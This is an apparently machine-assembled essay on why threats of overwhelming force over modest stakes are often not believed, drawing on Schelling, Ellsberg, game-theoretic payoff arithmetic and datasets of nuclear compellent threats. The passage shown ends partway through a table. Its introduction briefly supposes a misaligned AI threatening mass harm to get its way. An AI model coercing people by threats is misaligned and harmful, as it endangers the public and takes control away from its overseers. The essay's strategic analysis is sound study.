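# Why Threats of Overwhelming Force over Modest Stakes Are Not Believed

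## Compellence, and what makes a threat believable

A coercive threat is a promise to harm someone unless they comply. One of the older puzzles in the study of war is why a state that can destroy another often cannot use threats to make it give up something small. In January 1968 North Korea, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the American intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* and its crew. The United States had thousands of warheads and wanted only its ship and sailors back. North Korea held the crew for eleven months, released them after an American general signed an apology, and still has the ship.

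The usual explanation is that the target thinks the threatener is bluffing, because the target can see that carrying out the threat would harm the threatener more than getting what it wants would benefit it. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, because the gap between the force and the demand is widest there. The explanation also bears on a newer worry, that a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend and would oppose) might one day threaten mass harm to get its way. Whether anyone would believe such a threat depends on how many of the reasons for doubting a state also apply to an AI.

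### The power to hurt and the power to take

Part of the puzzle goes away once one separates using armed force to take or hold something, like a valley or a port, from using it to hurt people. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that hurting people gains nothing directly. Apart from revenge and sport, its only use is to change somebody's mind, so it works best as a threat that never has to be carried out. Taking something by force, however, requires actually using that force.

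Schelling illustrates compellence with a simple example from unarmed combat. A policeman can knock a man out with a few blows, but to get him to jail he needs the man to walk. He therefore uses a "come-along" hold, which hurts until the man does. Coercion that requires someone to act works the same way, so it depends on a kind of cooperation from the victim. Soldiers tend to dislike this idea. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, says many of them believe one should fight enemies, not bargain with them.

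Nuclear weapons let a state hurt the other side's people at will without first defeating their army, which it usually had to do before 1945. But they don't add much to its ability to take things. Schelling wrote that nobody believed the Soviet Union could take Chicago or Hawaii from the United States, but nobody doubted that it could kill people and wreck buildings there. A nuclear power that wants something it cannot seize still has to get the other side to hand it over.

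### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means using a threat to stop someone from doing something they have not yet done. The American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War is the standard example. Its roughly 7,000 soldiers were deep inside Soviet-controlled territory and had no hope of holding the city against the Red Army. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, that they could die, and in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop there.

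Compellence means using a threat to make someone do something or undo something already done. Schelling chose the word because "coercion" also covers deterrence and he found no existing word that fit. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States first tried to deter the Soviet Union from putting offensive weapons in Cuba by warning against it. When the warning failed, the United States had to compel the Soviet Union to remove the missiles, which Schelling calls the more complicated task.

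Much of the complication comes from who has to make the next move. A driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat and can sit there all day, because any collision is up to the other driver. A driver who wants the parked car gone has to drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, understood the advantage of sitting still. In a story Schelling repeats, he liked to say that nobody should fight a war over Berlin. When someone pointed out that this applied to him too, he agreed, but added that "you are the ones that have to cross a frontier."

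This matters a great deal for threats that are too big for their purpose. A trip-wire can threaten an explosion far out of proportion to what it protects, because the intruder would set it off, and if the threat works there is no explosion. But if someone holds a large bomb and threatens to throw it unless the target moves, the target can stay put, and the threatener must then decide whether to throw it. Schelling argues that nobody will believe this threat until the bomb is in the air, when the damage is already done.

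Compellence also needs a deadline, whereas deterrence can go on indefinitely. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes on credible commitments, gives the example of Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, who declared during the Cuban missile crisis that he would wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this exceedingly bad strategy, because the Soviets needed the delay to get the missiles working. A deadline is hard to set, because it must give the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. When the deadline passes, everyone also finds out whether the threatener meant it, which a bluffer would prefer to avoid.

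A threat also depends on assurance, the target's belief that compliance will bring safety and not a further demand. "One more step and I shoot" provides this assurance, which the threatener confirms every day by not firing while the target stays put. After "Move back a mile or I shoot," the target has to wonder whether a demand for a second mile will follow. Schelling noted that once the missiles were out of Cuba, the Americans might have demanded the removal of the anti-aircraft batteries as well.

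A threat works better if the harm has some natural connection to the demand. Soviet harassment of airliners in the Berlin air corridor would plainly have been about the corridor. If the Soviets had instead harassed the same airline over the Pole to make it stop flying to Berlin, the airline would have wondered what else Moscow wanted. A threat to destroy a city has almost no such connection. It could accompany any demand, so the target cannot tell from it where the demands will end.

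Finally, complying with a compellent threat is a public act of submission, so the target must accept humiliation as well as meet the demand. China never had to admit that American threats kept it from invading Taiwan, and the Soviet Union never had to admit that it had wanted Western Europe. But when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, it could not pretend that it had been about to do so anyway.

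### The size of the demand and the size of the stakes

I define the size of a demand as what the target would lose by complying, including pride and reputation, so a demand that looks trivial on a map may be quite large. The stakes are what the dispute is worth to the side making the threat, which can be much more than the value of the disputed object itself.

Quemoy is a small island close to the Chinese coast that the Nationalists, who had fled to Taiwan, still held in the 1950s. The United States threatened Communist China over it, with the modest demand that China leave the island alone. Hardly anyone in Washington cared about the island, and Schelling thought that almost everyone in America, probably including the President, would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk it. Yet John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, held that the United States must not leave under duress. Once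 Beijing had made an issue of Quemoy, the American position toward Communist China was at stake, and a retreat would have looked the same whatever the island was worth.

A threat's credibility depends on what the threatener would lose by letting a refusal pass, not just on the size of the demand. Still, most small demands do arise from small disputes, so a state that wants others to believe more is at stake has to persuade them. Schelling warned that a country can be exceptionally concerned about only so many things. If Congress passed a solemn resolution for every small place it wanted the Soviets to leave alone, the resolutions would stop meaning much.

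### Credibility

Credibility is the target's belief that the threatener will carry out the threat if the target refuses, so a sincere threat can lack credibility and a bluff can have it. Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies bombs to anarchists walks around London with explosives in his coat and a detonator in his hand. The police leave him alone because they think he would blow himself up along with them, and this belief would protect him even if it were false.

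What should a sensible target believe? Ohnishi, in *Compellence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2024 study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the target as weighing how bad the threatened harm is, how likely it is, and what compliance would cost. For nuclear threats the first of these is rarely in doubt. The second is the trouble, and it turns on timing. Slantchev observes that promises cost their maker something when they succeed, while threats cost something when they fail. Before the target answers, the threat is cheap and may win everything. After a refusal it has already failed to do what it was for, and the threatener faces a fresh choice between paying to carry it out and paying to back down. The target has to guess which the threatener will then prefer. (The arithmetic of that choice comes down to a single comparison of costs.)

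Someone in a rowing boat tells a passenger, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The speaker is able to do it, and drowning is clearly worse than rowing. But the passenger knows that the speaker would have to choose to drown too, and so will not believe the threat.

A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, though people often conclude otherwise from examples like this. Slantchev shows this with a simplified version of the missile crisis, in which numbers stand for how good or bad each outcome is for each side. The United States imposes a blockade. If the Soviets respect it, the Americans get 2 and the Soviets get −2. If the Soviets run it and the Americans do nothing, the Americans get −15 and the Soviets get 5. If the Soviets run it and the Americans fight, the Americans get −10 and the Soviets get −5. War is twice as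 bad for the Americans as for the Soviets, but the threat is credible because the Americans would still rather fight than do nothing.

The threat works anyway. If the Soviets run the blockade, the Americans must choose between −10 for fighting and −15 for backing down, so they fight. The Soviets foresee this and compare −5 for a war with −2 for turning their ships around, so they turn around. Each side decides by comparing its own possible outcomes, without weighing its losses against the other side's.

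The same numbers show that being able to hurt the target more is not enough either. If war gave the Americans a payoff of −20 instead of −10, they would rather back down, at −15, and the Soviets could safely run the blockade even if their own payoff from war were −100. A nuclear power making a disproportionate threat can therefore truthfully point out that its target would suffer far more in a war, and the target can agree but still refuse because it expects the nuclear power to back down.

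### The quarrel over massive retaliation

American strategists already had this argument in the 1950s, over a policy that depended on threatening too much. On 12 January 1954 Dulles told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that no local defence could by itself contain the land power of the Communist world. The government had therefore decided to rely mainly on a great capacity "to retaliate instantly by means and at places of our choosing" (reprinted in TIME's *The New Focus*, 1954). This policy, which became known as massive retaliation, was also supposed to save money. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international politics, counted at least fifteen references to cost in the speech, which was about 3,500 words long.

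In *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (March 1954), Morgenthau argued that atomic retaliation is a sure deterrent only for a country with a monopoly of atomic weapons or a vast superiority in them, and he asked what would happen once the other side could strike back. Before the new policy, the United States could have met a local attack by ignoring it, resisting on the spot as in Korea, or bombing its source. The new policy removed the option of resisting on the spot. Morgenthau feared that a government left with only the bomb or nothing would be more tempted to use the bomb, rather than concluding that the threat was empty.

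Other critics placed more emphasis on whether the threat would be believed. Henry Kissinger, then a young Harvard academic, objected in *Force and Diplomacy in the Nuclear Age* (1956) that the doctrine "poses risks for us out of proportion to the objectives to be achieved." Sir Anthony Buzzard, a retired British admiral, proposed "graduated deterrence" instead. According to American Foreign Relations' *Massive retaliation questioned*, the critics agreed that nuclear threats would become credible only if the United States could respond in proportion. Slantchev gives a classroom example in which the Soviets invade a small country of one million people. He says Washington probably could not credibly threaten to destroy Moscow, with its ten million, in reply, and that the Russians knew it.

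The critics accepted that nuclear threats can work. Pollack (2017) explains in *Thomas Schelling* that a promise to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons is fairly easy to believe, since vengeance alone might ensure it. A threat to use them in response to a limited conventional attack on something peripheral is harder to believe. Witteried, an American officer who reviewed the debate in 1972 in *A Strategy of Flexible Response*, similarly judged massive retaliation reasonably effective in Western Europe, where the stakes had always been high, and least effective where American and Soviet power did not directly meet. In 1959 General Maxwell Taylor, a former Army Chief of Staff, concluded that the United States should be able to respond to any attack with forces suited to it, and the Kennedy administration largely adopted his programme.

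We can't know how many small aggressions the policy prevented, because a government that a threat has deterred need never mention it. But the policy was one of deterrence, and deterrent threats are easier to make than compellent ones. A state that struggles to convince others it would start a nuclear war to stop a minor invasion should find it even harder to convince them it would start one because they refused to hand something over. Schelling granted that the United States could lay down whatever rules it liked if it could make the Soviets believe it would launch a general war over every minor breach of etiquette. But he thought the Soviets would expect it to think the matter over and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance."

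## The arithmetic of a disproportionate threat

Whether a threat works depends on two comparisons of losses. If the target refuses, the threatener compares what it would lose by carrying out the threat with what it would lose by backing down. Before answering, the target has to guess the result of that comparison, then compare what it would lose by refusing with what it would lose by complying.

### Two comparisons

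The threatener's comparison comes first because the target's depends on it. If the threatener lets a refusal pass, it suffers a loss, B, most of which is damage to its reputation and to its leader's standing at home. If it carries out the threat, it suffers a different loss, C, which includes the harm from anything the target and everyone else would do in return. It carries out the threat only if B is greater than C.

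As in Slantchev's version of the missile crisis, how much the target would suffer plays no part in that comparison. The prize has mostly dropped out as well. Bombing a country that refuses to return a ship does not bring the ship back, so the value of the ship matters only to the extent that it makes backing down more painful. (An army that can seize the thing it asked for is better placed, because its prize offsets part of C.)

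The target does not know B and C exactly, so it can only guess at the probability, q, that B is larger than C. H is the harm the target would suffer from the threatened action, and D is what it would lose by complying. If the target refuses, its expected loss is qH, so it complies only if qH > D, or q > D/H.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay on how threats work, gives a small example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000. The demand is a tenth of the threatened harm, so Bob should pay only if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she would press the button. If the two will never meet again and nobody is watching, backing down costs Alice nothing and pressing costs her $500, so Bob can refuse.

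The rule assumes that compliance ends the danger. If the target thinks the threatener might attack anyway, only the reduction in the chance of attack counts. Suppose H is 1,000, D is 1, and the target sees a 0.2% chance of attack if it refuses and a 0.1% chance if it complies. Complying then lowers its expected loss by 1, which is exactly what it gives up by meeting the demand. A threatener with a very destructive weapon therefore has to be unusually good at reassuring the target that compliance will prevent an attack.

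### When a bigger threat is a weaker one

If q stayed the same, more harm would always make a threat stronger, but C tends to rise with H. Slantchev observes that an opponent who stands to lose everything will fight back as hard as he can, and outsiders also have more reason to punish a larger atrocity. As C rises, B is less likely to exceed it, so q falls.

Suppose carrying out a threat harms the threatener a tenth as much as it harms the target. The target thinks there are 2 chances in 1,000 that this threatener would lose more than 100 by backing down, and 5 chances in 100,000 that it would lose more than 1,000. The target would lose 1 by meeting the demand.

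| | Smaller threat | Larger threat |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the target (H) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of carrying it out (C) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of execution (q) | 0.002 | 0.00005 |
| Expected harm (q × H) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of complying (D) | 1 | 1 |
| Target's choice | comply | refuse |

The harm has grown tenfold, but the chance of execution, q, has fallen by a factor of forty, so the expected harm is a quarter of what it was. The larger threat is stronger than the smaller one only if q falls by less than a factor of ten. If the target had put q at 0.0005, the expected harm would have risen to 5 and the larger threat would have been stronger.

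Whether a bigger threat works worse depends on what the target believes about extreme cases, specifically how quickly the chance that B exceeds some figure shrinks as the figure grows. As C rises, q falls quickly if the target thinks almost no one could care that much about a small dispute, and slowly if the target thinks the threatener may be a fanatic. The argument also assumes that C rises with the size of the threat. If Alice could wipe out a million dollars of Bob's money for the same $500, the bigger button would be at least as good a threat as the smaller one.

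### Threats that would not survive a refusal

Game theorists have a formal version of the threatener's comparison. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual notion of a stable outcome, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. An absurd threat can be part of such an equilibrium. Suppose one state threatens to destroy both unless it is given an island, and the other gives up the island. Neither has reason to change course, because the threatener got the island without having to carry out the threat, and the target, believing the threat, avoided destruction.

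The problem is that the threat concerns a situation that never arose. Subgame perfection, a stricter test introduced by the German economist Reinhard Selten, requires each side's plan to be its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it hopes never to reach. A threat therefore counts only if the threatener would want to carry it out when the time came. To apply the test, one starts from the last decision in the game, works out what the player making it would do, and moves backwards, as the passenger in the rowing boat did.

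Cold War deterrence theory had trouble explaining why a nuclear threat would be believed. According to Zagare and Kilgour's *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), one strand of the theory assumed that nuclear war was so destructive that only an irrational leader would choose it. Theorists in this strand favoured the model of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver prefers winning to both swerving, both swerving to losing, and losing to a crash. A driver who knows that the other will not swerve does best to swerve himself, so neither can credibly threaten to drive on.

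Their alternative, like subgame perfection, requires players to be rational at every stage. Zagare (2023) accepts the unwelcome results, including that low-level conflicts and attacks on an ally are very difficult to deter. He thinks Russia might have invaded Ukraine even if Ukraine had kept the nuclear capability it gave up after the Soviet Union broke up.

When both sides know B and C, q can only be 0 or 1. If q is 0, the size of the threatened harm makes no difference. Real targets are less certain, so they need a way to decide how much doubt they can tolerate.

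### Ellsberg's critical risk

In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, which RAND later reprinted (Ellsberg 1968), Daniel Ellsberg reduced coercion to a table with four boxes. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept the answer or punish it. Ellsberg noted that threats are inherently somewhat implausible, because carrying them out usually harms the threatener or is irrational. The threatener's problem is to make punishment plausible enough that the victim complies.

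A target should give in to a threat if it thinks the chance of punishment is above its critical risk, the chance at which complying and resisting look equally bad, and should resist if it thinks the chance is lower. The critical risk is D divided by H, which is one in 1,000 for the smaller threat in the table and one in 10,000 for the larger. The target put the chance that the threat would be carried out at twice the critical risk for the smaller threat and half the critical risk for the larger.

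In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Ellsberg worked out the formula for a different decision, whether to launch a nuclear war. To illustrate his method with made-up numbers, suppose that for the Soviet Union peace is worth 0, striking first is worth −30 and suffering an American first strike is worth −100. Striking first means a certain loss of 30, and waiting risks a loss of 100, so the critical risk is 30%. A Soviet leader who thought an American attack more likely than that would do better to strike.

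In this version, unlike in the two-choice model, a larger threat can provoke an attack. Ellsberg considered an American proposal to put missiles in Europe at fixed, poorly protected sites. The missiles would increase the damage from an American first strike but add little to retaliation, because a Soviet first strike could destroy them on the ground. If they lowered the Soviet payoff from an American first strike from −100 to −150, the critical risk would drop from 30% to 20%. In the blackmail formula, a lower critical risk makes the victim readier to give in, but here it makes the victim readier to attack. A larger threat gives the target more reason to escape it, and compliance may not be the best way to do so.

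A later paper, *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, gave critical risk a firmer foundation by treating a nuclear crisis as a bargaining game in which the players have incomplete information. Slantchev shows that the side willing to tolerate the greater risk need not win, because a less determined state can bluff successfully for as long as its opponent is unsure how determined it is. Ellsberg himself saw limits to the arithmetic, saying that the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates and that successful blackmail is therefore an art in the end.

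### Why is a tiny chance not enough?

If H is vast, the critical risk is tiny. A country threatened with destruction ten million times worse than the loss from complying should give in unless it is more than 99.99999% sure the threat is a bluff, and nobody is that sure about a foreign leader. On this view, a disproportionate threat should be almost impossible to resist, and the puzzle is why states do not make such threats all the time.

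Theory supports the objection. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain in a paper on the Cuban missile crisis that nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds, so there is no apparent upper limit to its size. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, imagines someone who wants to threaten with tear gas but has only a grenade. If the threat works, the grenade's excess force does him no harm. Schelling also gives a formula for the victim's critical risk, the chance of punishment above which the victim gives in. If complying is worth 0 to the victim, defiance without punishment 1, and defiance with punishment −X, the critical risk is 1/(1 + X), which approaches zero as X grows.

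Real cases also support this. The West stayed out when the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian rising of 1956. In Schelling's account, it did so because the Soviet Union was strong enough and "likely enough" to react to make Hungary not worth the risk; the reaction did not have to be certain. The example is imperfect, because the Soviet Union was deterring intervention and cared a great deal about Hungary. A bank robbery is a purer case. In December 1958 an elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter, with a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it unless the teller filled a bag with cash. The economist Tim Harford, who tells the story in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), observes that throwing it would have gained her nothing and lengthened her prison sentence. The teller paid anyway, and when the police arrested her at a second robbery, the glass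 held tap water.

Some scholars expect the same from states. *Standoffs*, a book on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, describes the view that a target without nuclear weapons will usually back down rather than risk provoking a nuclear power.

#### What failure costs the threatener

One reply is that a threat avoids losses only if it works, and the threatener cannot be sure that it will. According to Schelling, a threat can fail because the threatener misjudges what the target wants, the message does not get through, or the target has already committed itself to refusing. Suppose the threatener would gain 1 by winning and lose 100 by carrying out the threat. If it intends to follow through, it comes out ahead on average only if the chance of refusal is below one in 101, so it must be about 99% sure of success. If it is bluffing and would lose 1 by backing down, it needs only slightly better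 than even odds of success.

The target can make the same calculation. A threat of ruin over a small matter is a good bet for a bluffer and a terrible one for someone who means it, so most people who make such threats should be bluffing. That lowers q before the target knows anything about the particular threatener. But sincere threateners sometimes misjudge their chances. Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that greater military power emboldens coercers to make riskier demands. In 1939 Stalin demanded territory from Finland, believing that the Finns would not dare stand up to Soviet power. They refused, he invaded, and the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Stalin was sincere but overconfident, though his threat was easier to believe than one of pure punishment because his army could take the land he wanted.

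#### The price of inviting more demands

The most important reply concerns D. A target who gives in loses more than the thing handed over, because the threatener and anyone else watching learn that this target yields to threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of an extortionist who demands $10,000. Giving in may cost the victim far more than that once one counts the threats it encourages. If several extortionists can threaten the same victim, the victim may be unable to satisfy them all, which makes a general policy of refusing look even better.

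Suppose a target that gives in would lose another 10 to further demands, for a total loss of 11. The smaller threat in the table carried an expected harm of 2, so the target now refuses it instead of complying. The larger threat carried an expected harm of 0.5, so the target refuses it by a wider margin. Any further loss above 1 would be enough to make the target refuse the smaller threat.

A target that gives in once but expects to refuse the next demand has made a concession only to delay the same danger. The delay may be worth the concession, for instance if the threatener's government is about to fall. Otherwise it is better to refuse now.

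The bank teller's behaviour fits this reply better than it first appears. The money belonged to the bank, so D was close to zero for the teller, and the bank would bear the cost of any later robberies. Banks did care about later robberies, and according to Harford they began installing locks, alarms and other systems that staff could not override, so tellers could no longer comply. Governments do something similar when they announce that they will never pay ransoms, because the announcement makes it more embarrassing for them to give in.

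#### How people treat small chances

There is also evidence that decision makers do not weigh small chances of disaster as the objection requires. After reading the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, Ellsberg concluded that presidents and their advisers would take wild gambles, even at the risk of catastrophe, for a chance to avoid a certain short-term loss. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later studied this pattern in prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risks. For the target of a threat, complying is the certain loss and refusing is the gamble, so a government that thinks this way will refuse more often than the arithmetic justifies.

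But the psychology also points in the other direction. Prospect theory holds that people who do not ignore a small probability altogether tend to give it too much weight. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) found that when the odds are unclear, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. The odds of nuclear war are very unclear. A target whose best estimate was 0.00005 but who acted as if it were 0.0002 would give in to the larger threat if doing so meant losing only 1.

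With the further demands included, that much caution is no longer enough to make the target comply with the larger threat. Complying would mean a loss of 11, so the target would have to act as if the threat had a 0.0011 chance of being carried out, which is 22 times its best estimate. For the smaller threat the multiple is only 5.5, and a frightened cabinet might be that cautious.

#### Where the reply is weak

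Adding 10 to the loss from complying multiplies the critical risk by eleven, and multiplying the threatened harm by eleven cancels that increase. At a harm of ten million, a target that expects to lose another 10 to further demands should still give in if it sees more than about one chance in 900,000 that the threat will be carried out. The reply holds only if the loss from further demands grows along with the threat, or if q keeps falling.

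The target's losses from further demands may well grow. A threatener that finds it can collect 1 by threatening ruin has no reason to stop after collecting 10 more, and in the worst case the target would hand over nearly everything. How far the target should expect this to go depends on how much the threatener wants, which is hard to know at the first demand.

Whether q keeps falling is more doubtful. It would stop falling if the target thought that some leaders would carry out their threats whatever the consequences for themselves. If the target believes one leader in 5,000 is like that, q cannot drop below 0.0002. A harm of 10,000 then carries an expected loss of at least 2, and beyond that point every increase in harm makes the threat stronger. Leaders need not be mad to act this way. McDermott and co-authors argue in *International Security* that human emotions introduce chance into nuclear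 bargaining in ways that cost-benefit reasoning does not predict. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a pot of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Laboratory subjects often reject offers they find unfair, though it costs them money. A leader whose demand has met with contempt might behave the same way.

No one can measure q closely enough to say which side of the line it falls on. Hellman, writing on how to estimate the risk of nuclear war, says it is often difficult to tell which of two crises was more dangerous, and defends estimates that are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The two values of q in the table differ by a factor of forty, which is within that margin, so a real target could not tell them apart.

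The reply is therefore fairly strong when the target knows the threatener well enough to be confident that it values its own survival, and when the threat is large but limited. It is weak when the target cannot set an upper limit on how much harm the threatener would do to itself.

### Why a small demand pulls both ways

Since the critical risk is D divided by H, a threatener could also lower it by asking for less. In Sechser's model of coercion, this always makes refusal less likely. A coercer that asks for too little will surely get it but will gain little, so it must decide how much to risk for a larger prize. Stalin's negotiators tried to find the right amount in 1939, at one point showing the Finns a map and asking repeatedly whether they would perhaps give up this island. The Finns saw the purpose of the question and refused to cooperate.

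In that model, however, a refusal leads automatically to war. If the threatener can choose whether to fight, a smaller demand also lowers B, because the threatener loses little by letting a refusal over a trifle pass. The lower B in turn lowers q. With a harm of 1,000 and a q of 0.002, the expected harm is 2, so the target complies with a demand of 1. If the threatener cuts the demand to 0.1 and the target concludes that hardly anyone would start a war over that, q might fall to 0.00005. The expected harm is then 0.05, which is less than 0.1, so the target refuses. Cutting the demand helps only if q falls by a smaller proportion than D does.

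The best demand for a threatener is one that the target would lose little by meeting and that the target can see matters enormously to the threatener. Such demands are uncommon. The target's loss from complying, D, also has a minimum, because the humiliation of complying does not shrink with the size of the demand. It may even grow as the demand gets smaller, since giving up something trivial under threat of annihilation is a more obvious submission than giving up a province.

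Slantchev uses salami tactics, or advancing in steps too small to provoke a response, to show how hard it is to punish small moves. He imagines the Soviet Union sending military advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades to Berlin to help with training, then a division to keep order after some border incidents, and finally closing the corridor to West Berlin. Nuclear war would not look like a sensible response to any single step.

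The target of a compellent threat can use the same method by complying in part. Each concession leaves the threatener with a smaller grievance to go to war over. In 1968 North Korea released the 82 surviving crew members of the *Pueblo* but kept the ship. The United States had not used its weapons to free the crew, and it did not use them to recover the ship.

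## What the record of compellent threats shows

*Standoffs* counts 41 failed threats of force by one nuclear-armed state against another state between 1945 and 2001, including the *Pueblo*. A threat failed if the state making it did not get everything it demanded without a fight. The count grew out of earlier work by two American political scientists, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), who concluded in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* that nuclear weapons do not help a state get its way by threats.

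### Threats by states with and without nuclear weapons

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another make some material change and threatened military force if it refused. He left out threats between states already at war. He kept threats that look like bluffs in hindsight, because the targets could not have known that at the time. When several states threatened the same target together, he counted each separately, which gives 242 pairs of threatener and target. About 50 of the threateners had nuclear weapons.

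*Standoffs* counts a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatener did not have to use force. The 1990 ultimatum telling Iraq to leave Kuwait is therefore a failure, even though an American-led coalition then drove the Iraqi army out. By this definition, nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. The success rate was 16% when only the threatener had nuclear weapons and 33% in all other cases.

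After allowing for the balance of conventional forces, the issue in dispute and a few other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann still estimated a lower chance of success for nuclear states (29% against 41%). The difference was not statistically significant, so these figures do not show that nuclear weapons are a handicap. The result did not change when they counted warheads, or when they used a looser definition of success that included cases where the target met only some of the demands or the threatener used limited force.

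Their explanation rests on the same comparison of B and C. A compellent threat works best when the threatener could seize the disputed thing anyway or could punish the target at little cost to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing things, and other states would impose heavy costs on a country that used them, so C is very high. B is rarely high enough to exceed it. They write that the survival of the threatener or its government was not at stake in any of the 41 failures.

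The 210 episodes provide less evidence than they appear to, because the nuclear states' ten successes come from only seven crises. Three of the ten are a single 1994 ultimatum telling the Bosnian Serbs to pull their heavy guns back from Sarajevo, which is counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. Still, a large advantage from nuclear weapons would be hard to miss. If they had doubled the 32% success rate, the nuclear states' roughly 50 threats would have produced about 32 successes instead of ten.

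### Winning a crisis and getting a demand met

Other scholars found the opposite. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, studied 36 crises from 1945 to 2000 that involved at least one nuclear-armed state (79 pairs of opponents). Nuclear states were more likely to prevail over non-nuclear ones, and those crises also ended sooner. The advantage shrank or vanished when both sides had nuclear weapons. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied only crises between nuclear states, 52 pairs in 20 crises, and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, estimates that the superior side is more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals. He argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, so its opponent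 gives way first.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counted. Kroenig, Beardsley and Asal all used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, a catalogue of crises that scholars compiled to study the causes of conflict. According to *Standoffs*, roughly 85% of the entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew in American aircraft to rescue hostages from rebels in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The catalogue records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither superpower had demanded anything of the other. It also records the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, because it does not separate winning by threat from winning by force. Nuclear states could therefore win more crises in this sense without being any better at getting their demands met.

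Another weakness of Kroenig's result is that it rests on a small number of crises. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed his data in *Survivability not Superiority*. Whether a state's arsenal could survive an attack seemed to matter most, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so small a sample. The dispute continues, and the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that the primary record often flatly contradicts the historical evidence cited to show that nuclear superiority matters.

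All three studies share a more basic limitation. They test whether having nuclear weapons helps, but hardly any of their cases contain a threat to use them. Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser searched the datasets for such threats and reported their counts in *Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 draft of the article that appeared in June 2026 as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*.

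| Study | Cases | What counts as winning | Result | Share with a nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | About 50 threats by nuclear states, compared with about 190 by others | Target meets every demand without a fight | Nuclear states do no better | 12% of the nuclear states' threats |
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs in 36 crises | Prevailing, by threat or by force | Nuclear states beat non-nuclear ones more often | 6% |
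| Kroenig | 52 pairs in 20 crises | Prevailing, by threat or by force | The side with more weapons wins more often | 17% |

The United States never threatened to use nuclear weapons to get the *Pueblo*'s crew back. The episode therefore shows that having the arsenal was not enough to frighten North Korea into compliance, but it does not show how North Korea would have responded to an explicit nuclear threat. Washington's silence may be evidence that its leaders doubted such a threat would work, since they would otherwise have had good reason to try it. But they may also have kept quiet because they thought the threat was wrong or too dangerous.

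### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser count a case only if a nuclear-armed state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if the target refused. The threat could be made in words or through actions such as putting nuclear forces on alert. They found ten such threats since 1945, in nine crises or wars, and judged three of them successful. They excluded twenty other well-known cases, some because the threat was meant to deter, like the American threats to China over Taiwan in the 1950s, and others because they found no nuclear threat. Eisenhower and Dulles later said that nuclear threats had helped end the Korean War in 1953, but none of the supposed messages to China stands up to scrutiny.

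They also argue that the threats reached their targets by two routes. In the first, which they call selection, the nuclear threat comes at the end of a quarrel that either side could have left earlier. A government that cared little about the dispute, or thought itself too weak, would already have given way. The two that remain tend to be well matched, since each had enough strength or determination to stay. The American political scientist James Fearon had made this argument about crises in general in the 1990s. States take account of what they can see of each other's power and interests before they enter a crisis, so these no longer predict who will back down once both are in it. The outcome then depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis, chiefly from costly or dangerous actions that a less determined state would avoid.

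Sechser's larger collection partly fits this. Threats that came with a mobilisation or conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded half the time, compared with one time in eight for threats without them. Some of that gap probably arises because states mobilise when they already care more.

In the second route, surprise, the target entered the dispute without considering the other side's nuclear weapons, or without knowing they existed. No targets have stayed out of these disputes for fear of the weapons, so a large nuclear advantage should help the threatener.

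| Year | Threatener | Target | Demand | Route | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal region | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
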